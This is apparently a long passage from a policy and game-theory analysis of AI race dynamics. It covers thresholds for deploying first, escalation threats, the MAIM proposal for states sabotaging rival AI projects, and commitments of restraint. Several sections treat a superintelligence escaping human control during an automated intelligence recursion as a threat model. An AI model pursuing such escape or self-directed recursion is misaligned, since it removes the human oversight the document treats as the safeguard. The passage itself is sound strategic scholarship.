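An escalation threat differs from a general increase in danger because it attaches the added risk to one of the rival's choices. Suppose a laggard in Tan's race tells the leader, "If you deploy first, I will release my own system untested." The leader expects the laggard to deploy if it waits, so *q* = 1. It believes that the laggard will carry out its threat with probability *c*, and that doing so would add *t* to the chance of disaster. Going first now has an expected extra cost of *ctD*, and the leader goes first only if *V* is above

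(*I* + *ctD*) / *p*.

This too is an extension of Tan's model. If the leader sees an even chance that the laggard will add 2 percentage points of risk, the threshold rises from 1.1 to 2.2 when a disaster costs 100, and to 12.2 when it costs 1,000. The threat can therefore deter the leader even though a worse disaster alone would not. (The formula leaves out the chance that the extra disaster also destroys the leader's prize, which would raise the threshold slightly further.)

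One of Tan's proposed remedies works in a similar way. Each developer would have to deposit money with a regulator before deployment and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Only the developer that deploys could lose the money, so the cost would not cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2*D* to make a developer as cautious as someone who counted both competitors' losses, and concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. A laggard's threat also makes going first less attractive, but it does so by adding danger that the laggard shares.

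The threat is weaker if the leader doubts the laggard's assurance. If the leader thinks the laggard would release an untested system with probability *c*₀ even if the leader waited, the threshold becomes (*I* + (*c* − *c*₀)*tD*)/*p*. When *c*₀ equals *c*, the threshold falls back to 1.1, however dangerous the untested system is.

### Fear of a careless rival

A competitor may fear a disaster greatly and still race because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Let *r* be the chance that the rival's AGI would be safe, as the competitor sees it. If the rival is certain to deploy, the competitor's threshold for going first is

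(*I* − (*p* − *r*)*D*) / *p*.

Tan calls (*p* − *r*)*D* the "saviour premium", the expected harm that a competitor thinks it can prevent by deploying in place of its rival. It can be large even when the difference in safety is small. If the harm from a disaster is 100 and the competitor thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 89 percent, the threshold is zero, so the competitor would deploy however little AGI was worth to it. If the harm is 1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. When a competitor thinks its own AGI is safer, a worse disaster therefore makes it deploy sooner.

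Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each presented their own company's progress as protection against less responsible rivals. They cannot all be right that their own system is the safest, but each could act on that belief.

The saviour premium makes it risky for a laggard to threaten to cut its safety work. Dropping tests to make the threat believable could lower the leader's estimate of *r* from 90 to 88 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 100, this drop moves the leader's threshold from 1.1 to below zero. The leader then has a strong reason to deploy at once, provided that doing so would prevent the laggard's system from being used.

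A competitor that fears a careless rival might still wait if it thought the rival could be persuaded to hold back. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent risk of disaster from its own AGI and a 20 percent risk from its rival's. If the rival would deploy with probability *q*, waiting carries a risk of 20 percent times *q*. A worse disaster makes the competitor more cautious if *q* is below one half and hastier if *q* is above it. In all of these cases, the effect of a larger disaster depends on whether the competitor thinks going first is riskier than waiting.

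### When standing aside is the best choice

A rival that is certain to deploy may do so more safely once nobody is racing against it. Participants in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion of AI safety, considered two teams that would rather win than lose, and rather lose than cause a disaster. One participant suggested that the teams might keep accepting a little more risk to get ahead, as in a dollar auction. In that game, the two highest bidders both pay but only the higher one gets the dollar, so they may keep bidding after the price passes a dollar.

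Another participant replied that a team running a 99 percent risk, against a rival running 98 percent, could drop out and let the rival finish at a risk of about 1 percent. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −100, dropping out has an expected value of −1, while continuing and finishing first has an expected value of −98. The participant also cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with another project and help it under certain conditions.

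Standing aside can have a large effect in Tan's model too, if the rival uses the extra time for safety. The model's chance of safe AGI is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. If this chance is 90 percent, doubling the time raises it to 99 percent. Suppose the rival would spend twice as long on safety research if it had no competitor, and that a disaster means a loss of 100. The threshold for going first then rises from 1.1 to 11.1, even though the rival is certain to deploy eventually.

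Tan accepts part of this reasoning. If reliable monitoring shows a leader that its rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can take more care and ignore the pressure to go first. But monitoring may also show a laggard that the leader is about to finish, and the laggard may then deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

In the 2019 discussion, the first participant agreed that a team could back down, but pointed out that each would want the other to do so first. The teams would then be playing chicken. A worse disaster would make both teams more willing to back down, but it wouldn't determine which one should.

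Whether an AI race becomes a game of chicken depends partly on whether a second racer adds to the danger. *Claim*, a forum post about AI race dynamics, compares two versions of the same game. In one, the first safe AI lets its developer control all other AI development, so only one system can cause a disaster. A developer whose rival races then always does at least as well by racing too. In the other, each racer's system adds a separate risk, and joining the race is worthwhile only if that risk is low.

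If safe AI is worth 1 to its developer and 0 to the other side, and a disaster is worth −1 to both, the post's formulas give these results for the version with separate risks:

| Risk of disaster from each system | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race | Race |
| 33% to 50% | Race | Hold back |
| Above 50% | Hold back | Hold back |

The middle row is a game of chicken, so an escalation threat can work there. The post used software to solve the game, without a careful check of the results, but these conditions do follow from the payoffs.

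Abraham and colleagues regard the game of chicken as an unrealistic model of AGI competition, but their own model imposes the full shared cost even if only one country accelerates. They acknowledge that countries might choose differently if the risk were higher when both accelerated. In the earlier example, suppose the shared cost is 10 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Accelerating alone is still worth 70, compared with 60 for mutual restraint. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 30 by holding back and only 20 by accelerating too. This is a game of chicken, in which a larger shared danger can make one country yield.

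### When competitors disagree about the danger

Competitors act on what they believe about the danger and about each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, examines two sides that can each build superintelligent AI or pause. A mutual pause is worth 0 to both. Losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is worse. The essay finds that mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance of disaster is higher than

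*W* / (*W* + *L*),

where *W* is the gain from winning and *L* is the loss from a disaster. This is the formula for resolve, with a mutual pause as the alternative to winning. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the required chance is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the required chance is 1 percent.

The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI does not allow deterrence as nuclear weapons do. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but on the view Ash is criticizing, building AGI is the same as using it. If a rival secretly built safe AGI, a country would have no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster were well above 50 percent. According to the essay, the chance would need to be that high only if a disaster were no worse than winning is good.

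But Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret still has merit. In the essay's model, a side that knows its rival is building does better to build too, unless disaster is certain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a trust dilemma in which racing is also the best reply to a racing rival. A side will prefer to pause only if it has some confidence that its rival will pause too.

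Although the essay does not do so, we can use its payoffs to calculate how confident a competitor must be that its rival will pause. If *d* is the chance of disaster, and a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, pausing is better when the rival's chance of pausing exceeds (1 − *d*)/(9*d*).

| Estimated chance of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Building is better even if the rival is certain to pause |
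| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Suppose one government thinks the chance of disaster is 20 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent. The less worried government builds whatever its rival does. The more worried one would prefer a mutual pause, but if it knows what its rival believes, it builds too, so one confident government is enough to start the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way, and note that their results could change if their assessments differed.

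The LessWrong essay argues that most heads of leading Western AI companies take the danger seriously enough to make an agreement feasible. It reports that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". But under the table's assumptions, someone who put the chance at exactly 10 percent would need to be certain that the rival would pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites open letters and opinion polls to argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Public concern may put pressure on governments, but it is weak evidence of what the officials making the decision believe.

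Whether a threat deters a rival also depends on the rival's own estimate of the risk. Suppose a laggard thinks its untested system would add 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, while the leader thinks it would add 0.1. Both see a 50% chance that the laggard will carry out its threat, and both count a disaster as a loss of 100. By the laggard's estimate, the leader should go first only if the prize is worth more than 3.9, but by the leader's own estimate, a prize worth more than about 1.2 is enough. If the prize is worth 3, the laggard expects the leader to wait, but the leader goes ahead, and the laggard must then back down or carry out its threat.

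An accident could bring their estimates closer together, but its effect would depend on what the leader learned from it. Tan's pessimism about warning shots comes from treating them mainly as evidence that disasters are worse than people thought. An accident might also make the leader less confident in its own system or make its rival more likely to pause. If *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and *q* from 1 to 0.5, with a loss of 100 from a disaster, the threshold for going first would rise from 1.1 to 52. But if the leader concluded only that the laggard was careless, the saviour premium would grow and the leader would have more reason to hurry.

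## Threats by states to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects to lose an AI race can try to stop the leader from finishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

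The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

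### Why a state would attack a rival's project

*Superintelligence* means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Such a state would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A superintelligence that escaped control could also harm everyone. Sabotaging the project might prevent both outcomes.

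*The Manhattan Trap* uses similar reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a reason to start a *preventive war*, a war to stop another state from becoming stronger. It would have to attack before the project was finished. Chinese leaders would not want a full nuclear war, but they might think they could keep a smaller attack from growing into one.

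On this argument, a state could race without seriously risking war only if its rivals did not realize what superintelligence could do, if the state could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they might win. Rivals that did not realize this would not be racing, so the state would have no reason to race. The project would be hard to hide because it would need so much energy and hardware. And if a rival still thinks it can win, it is probably so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

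Rivals that can steal the leader's research may keep up with it. Stopping that theft gives them more reason to attack, so better security does not solve the leader's problem.

A government that expected to lose its independence if a rival won the AI race would have the same motive for war whether or not it was right. That expectation could be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say that a decisive advantage would require a demanding set of technical conditions.

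The size of the expected gap also matters. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. It adds that China would probably be safe if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. A close race may therefore reduce the risk of preventive war, although in several of the race models, competitors cut safety most when they are nearly level.

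### From espionage to wider war

MAIM arranges a state's possible responses in an *escalation ladder*, from mild and secret to open and violent. The right-hand column of the table lists some ways each step could lead to war.

| Step | What the state does | How it could lead to war |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the rival's project | The rival takes the spying for preparation to attack |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly disrupts the project | The rival discovers the sabotage, or blames the wrong country |
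| Open cyberattack | Disables the project's computers and admits it | The rival retaliates against other computer systems |
| Physical attack | Damages data centers | People die on the rival's territory, and its leaders feel they must respond |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | The two sides are already fighting and may not be able to stop |

The escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down, and each step shows that the attacker may be willing to go further. The attacker can also learn whether a milder step is enough. An attack creates a risk for both sides because neither fully controls what happens next, as in Schelling's threats that leave something to chance.

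Small risks of war add up if a state keeps escalating its efforts to stop a rival's AI project. Suppose, for illustration, that espionage carries a 1 percent chance of war, covert sabotage 2 percent, an open cyberattack 5 percent and a physical attack 20 percent. If the state takes all four steps and the rival refuses to stop, both face a total risk of about 26 percent.

MAIM also includes measures to keep this process under control. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. They would put large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They would try to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services, and avoid protecting their own projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Later they could add inspections and checks on where AI chips are.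 According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, and the system only has to work for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

### Whether states can see each other's progress

A government can respond to a dangerous project only if it knows about it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits, argues that the difficulty of observing rival projects is MAIM's main weakness. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centers, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

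Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new type of model and let China win.

Even a fairly accurate warning system would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the projects a government watches are dangerous, and that its analysts flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly attack harmless ones.

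Uncertainty may also lead a government to attack early. If each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, both have a reason to go first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM reduces the danger by encouraging governments to talk, escalate in steps and accept inspections.

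Governments would probably consider sabotage even without an announced policy, but announcing one would not necessarily make attacks less likely. The policy could discourage dangerous projects, or it could commit a government to attacking on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay series *Refining MAIM*, whose author does not claim to speak for the whole institute, calls part of the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line if it needs those inspections to know when the project has crossed it. The state would have to threaten something else, such as attacks on targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

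Governments could threaten any state that refuses inspections of its largest data centers, because a refusal is easy to see. But states and companies have many ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their designs from theft, and inspectors can be spies. A government that treated every refusal as proof of a bid for dominance could start a war over commercial secrets.

### How clear the red line has to be

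In MAIM, a *red line* is the point in AI development at which rivals would respond with sabotage. Hendrycks's main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which many AI systems do AI research without human help and build their successors. Many people expect this to be the quickest route to superintelligence. It is also a likely way to lose control, because humans would supervise very little of the work.

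The MIRI essay objects that this line comes too late. If AI systems are already improving themselves, a small delay in noticing or responding could be fatal. The line is also hard to locate because AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could use salami tactics, automating a little more each month. A government can't simply ban skill at AI research, since a model that is good at programming will probably have that skill too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training and testing it.

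Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Similarly, laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the term. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but think governments could clarify their intentions through continuing talks. If talks failed, a state could use a mild act of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

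The comparison with cyberattacks is weak because a government can easily avoid provoking retaliation by not attacking another country's power grid, whereas a country with a large AI industry moves toward the threshold for sabotage through ordinary business. It therefore needs to know roughly where that threshold is. If it finds out only when a rival sabotages one of its projects, each act of sabotage carries some risk of war.

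Both sides of this debate are open to an earlier line. The MIRI essay recommends one based on the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place, which outsiders could monitor more easily. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt to advanced AI development, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers that broke the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja say better monitoring could support earlier lines too. An earlier line would give governments more time to respond but would also delay more of AI's benefits, so states might be less willing to accept it.

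### Whether sabotage would work in time

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. If someone disrupts a training run, the developer can notice the damage and restart from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. Its author has also seen several role-playing exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage did not halt AI development in any of them, though the essay acknowledges that they are a small sample.

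Physical attacks might do more damage, but a country's AI industry may have many targets. In an earlier essay, Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile. The most advanced models require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind. These points make a long delay plausible, but they are weaker for a country with many separate projects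 than for one with a single huge project.

The ladder also needs time, because the attacker must give the rival a chance to respond to each step. According to the MIRI essay, some people think an intelligence recursion could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. A government could wait a month or two between steps if a recursion lasted a year, but it might have to begin with a physical attack if the recursion lasted three weeks. The ladder is meant to prevent that kind of sudden escalation.

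Even an effective attack may not deter. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers a successful attack also loses it, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop. A simple calculation shows how large the difference would have to be. Let *W* be what the state gains by winning instead of giving up, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, and *L* any other damage from the attack. If an attack is certain, continuing is worth

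(1 − *s*)*W* − *L*.

The state gives up only if its expected payoff from continuing is below zero. If winning is worth 100 (*W*), the state is certain its rival will attack, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, then the other damage from the attack (*L*) must be above 20. If sabotage works only half the time, *L* must be above 50. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time but the state sees only an even chance of an attack, *L* must be above 120, which is more than winning is worth.

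Strategists distinguish *deterrence by denial*, which means persuading a rival that its plan will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which means persuading it that the punishment will outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) begins as deterrence by denial. If sabotage is unreliable, the attacker must also threaten to destroy other things the rival values, which brings the two countries closer to war. This calculation leaves out the chance that superintelligence would escape its developers' control. That risk would make continuing less attractive to the rival, so it would be easier to deter.

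Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the rival. A threat aimed specifically at intelligence recursion might push a developer toward safer methods. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its response would reveal how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected sabotage. This reply makes MAIM easier to defend but sets a lower goal, because a state that delays a rival's bid for dominance by a year still faces the same threat afterward.

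### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Governments would more readily use the lower steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and that military cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. But these steps are also the least likely to end a project. An attack on dozens of data centers might end it, but the rival may doubt that any government would order one. The most believable sabotage may therefore be too weak to deter, as with the threats of nuclear-armed states that had little at stake.

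Mazarr doesn't consider the threat of large attacks credible, partly because no government could be sure enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a huge one, and that many national security analysts already understand this.

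They also expect attitudes to change. Most governments do not yet regard building superintelligence as an act of aggression, so an attack on a data center would look unprovoked. But few people in 1930 would have believed that peace could depend on each side's ability to destroy the other. If governments came to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, they could more easily justify sabotage as self-defense. The RAND critique describes the threat to sabotage as itself "unilateral and coercive".

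Deterrence would work only if both states saw the AI project as a threat to the rival's survival. Suppose China sees an American project that way, but American officials see it as ordinary research. They would not expect an attack, so they would have no reason to slow down, and China might then attack. The reverse mistake would be less violent, but deterrence would still fail, because a state cannot be deterred by an attack that its rival never considers making.

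Neither government currently seems to hold the beliefs that MAIM requires. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which defeat is not imminent. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as technology approaches AGI, so these views may not last.

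Mazarr thinks they are broadly correct. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. New weapons and scientific discoveries would also take years to test and manufacture. If so, no single moment would justify an attack, and a state that fell behind would usually have time to adjust. He accepts that a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

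If he is wrong and the change is sudden, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block any later attack. The threat of sabotage would then give it a reason to finish faster, as Mazarr and his colleagues warned. They feared that each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

### Whether a state that complies is safe

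A government threatened with sabotage may doubt that halting its AI project would end the threat, even though the project is the reason for it. The government would still have its data centers, researchers and trained models, and could start again in secret, so its rival might demand further concessions or continue the sabotage. The rival is also a competitor, so it might welcome damage even to AI services that threaten nobody.

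The state also needs to know that its rival won't go on to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the arrangement is mutual, since each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. They believe most states would prefer this to an unrestricted race, and that voluntary limits would be worth little without a way to detect and stop violations. The MIRI essay is less hopeful, because neither the United States nor China seems willing to accept a position in which it might be inferior. It suggests that researchers consider adding rewards to the threats, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

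The defenders and critics of MAIM disagree most sharply about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to remain vulnerable, and would see hostile intentions in a state that heavily protected its project and refused to negotiate. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China disperse and protect their data centers and prepare society to cope with AI-related attacks and accidents. They would also promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

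Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would make striking first the policy. Protecting data centers would remove the temptation to strike. This argument is strong if governments most fear a sudden attack. But if they most fear a rival's superintelligence, well-protected data centers could alarm them more, because they would be losing their last means of stopping it, and they might attack before the protection was complete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

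Whether it is safer to leave AI projects vulnerable to sabotage or to protect them depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. If the change would be gradual, as Mazarr expects, protection is probably safer, since a state could tolerate a rival's progress. If it would be sudden, protecting projects without reassuring rivals in some other way could cause war to start sooner.

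### How a leading state could promise not to dominate others

*Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise, which they call a commitment to *restraint*. They note that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, do not consider whether a state could earn that trust.

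Such a promise faces two special difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may mean little to a state that has become enormously rich and powerful. And even if American leaders are sincere now, they may change their minds once they can dominate everyone, or their successors may not be sincere.

Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of signaling between states to show how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be. Country A may soon gain a decisive advantage, and country B must decide whether to attack first. If there is a war, each loses *c*. If B waits and A uses its advantage, B loses *V*_B, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A would gain *V*_D from domination, while a restrained A would gain nothing. Before B decides, A can make a promise, and it will lose *m* if it breaks that promise.

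An aggressive A keeps its promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*_D. If A values domination at 1,000 and the damage to its reputation at 50, it will break the promise. The promise does not normally reveal A's intentions either, because an aggressive state would also make it to avoid an attack. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. Such a state would refuse to promise, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least *V*_D + *c*.

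They compare four ways to make a promise costly.

| Type of cost | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays only if it breaks its promise, for example through a damaged reputation | A dominant state may no longer care what others think |
| Sunk costs | The state pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state has even more to gain from preventing an attack, so it pays too |
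| Installment costs | The state pays later, whatever it does | The same as for sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | The state pays now and recovers the money or assets if it keeps its promise | The amount may be too small compared with the gains from domination |

These results assume that A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. This uncertainty can prevent an attack, because in the model B attacks only if its estimated chance of domination is greater than *c*/*V*_B. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the threshold is 20 percent.

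When B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage, A must persuade B that the chance of A being aggressive is below 20 percent. Suppose instead that B sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 60 percent chance that, if it is, A would get it. The chance that A gains the advantage is then 30 percent, so B holds back as long as it thinks A is less than 67 percent likely to be aggressive. A's promise not to be aggressive also has to last only until B catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

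Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon:

- American diplomats could repeat and explain the promise in regular talks. Words alone are cheap, but continuing contact would give rivals some evidence about whether American intentions had changed.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Current training methods cannot ensure that a system always follows them.
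- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and open secret AI weapons programs to more oversight by Congress. Announcing rules for such weapons might, however, convince rivals that the weapons are coming.
- Congress could strengthen its control over the use of force and covert action. It would have to word the law carefully, because one earlier bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, and a fast attack by AI weapons might not qualify.

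None of these measures would be enough alone, though Patell and Guest think several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain.

A stronger approach, called *foreclosure guarantees*, would make domination impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that could not or would not help attack another country's survival. Rivals would have to verify both that the known systems met this standard and that no secret ones existed. The guarantee would also have to cover any technology the AI helped invent and any later AI it helped build. Nobody yet knows how to do all this. A method for making AI systems keep a principle permanently could also preserve a bad principle, or make it harder to correct an AI that had gone wrong.

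Their more speculative proposals put something valuable at risk. In an *escrow* arrangement, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It is hard to know how many chips would be enough, and a dominant United States might take them back by force. *Active shields* would be weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal and correctly identify who attacked first, even if either side tried to fool them. Under *automatic degradation*, a system would lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike, so a false alarm could do great damage. The idea resembles the "snapback" mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the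 Security Council voted to prevent it.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they do not claim that it should. The escrow proposal also shows that restraint and MAIM can overlap. If a state keeps its AI chips in a foreign country, the host can disable them, much as rivals could disable an AI project under MAIM. However, the owner has agreed to this arrangement, and the host does not need to start a war to disable the chips.

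Even a credible promise by the United States not to use superintelligence against a rival would remove only one motive for sabotage. The rival might still fear that American developers would lose control of the system. To reassure it, the United States would also have to show that its project was safe.

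## How developers and governments bind themselves to race or to stop

To be believed, a government that promises not to dominate its rivals has to give up some of its freedom to change its mind, and so does a developer that threatens to keep racing whatever the danger. A *commitment device* is anything that stops a competitor from backing down or penalizes it for doing so. Schelling argued that the freedom to give way can be a weakness in bargaining, because a rival will press anyone who has it for concessions.

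### Four ways to give up a choice

A competitor can make its threat to race credible by paying for the capacity in advance. Suppose a developer threatens to train a large model unless its rival slows down. Training would bring in 50 and cost 60, of which 45 is for data centers. If the developer has built nothing, it would lose 10 by going ahead, so the rival can ignore the threat. Once it has spent the 45 and cannot get the money back, going ahead costs only another 15 and leaves it 35 better off than stopping, so the rival should expect it to race.

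Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Such spending commits a company to racing only if the company has no better use for what it buys. If the developer in the example could rent out its data centers for 40, it would gain more from that than from training the model. It could also use them to serve customers with its existing models, which adds little danger.

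A public pledge binds a competitor if it would suffer for breaking it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods. The public would soon learn of it if Anthropic shut them out.

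Employees can make breaking a pledge more damaging for a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down. People who came for a practice may leave if the company drops it. But the gain from breaking a pledge may grow as a race nears its end, while the damage stays about the same. Public statements can also bind a leader to race, since a president who has told voters that the country must win will find it embarrassing to slow down.

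Delegation means giving the decision to someone with different interests. In Schelling's example, a driver may not bother to sue over a car accident, but an insurance company has to protect its reputation for later cases, so its threat to sue is easier to believe. An AI developer could bind itself to stop by letting a regulator decide. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei proposed a law of this kind in November 2026. It would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

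A regulator would not lose sales by waiting, as a developer would, so rivals could more easily believe that it would refuse permission to proceed. Delegation can also commit a country to racing, for instance if its government puts a national AI project under an agency whose only task is to win.

An automatic trigger takes effect when a stated event happens, without a new decision. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). If the company allows no exceptions, its managers do not have to decide each time whether a rival is too close to wait. A government could commit itself to race with a law that suspends its safety rules when a rival begins a training run above a certain size. A mistaken report of such a run would then be enough to start a race.

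### When the rival does not see the commitment or does not believe it

A commitment can change a rival's behavior only if the rival knows about it. Suppose two developers are in a standoff like a game of chicken. If one presses on and the other gives way, the first gets 100 and the second gets 40. If both slow down, each gets 60. If both press on, each gets −100, which accounts for both the danger and the chance of profit.

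Developer A binds itself to press on. If B notices in time, B gives way and A gets 100. If B does not notice, we assume it presses on too, and both get −100. A does better on average than if both slowed down only if the chance that B notices is above 80 percent.

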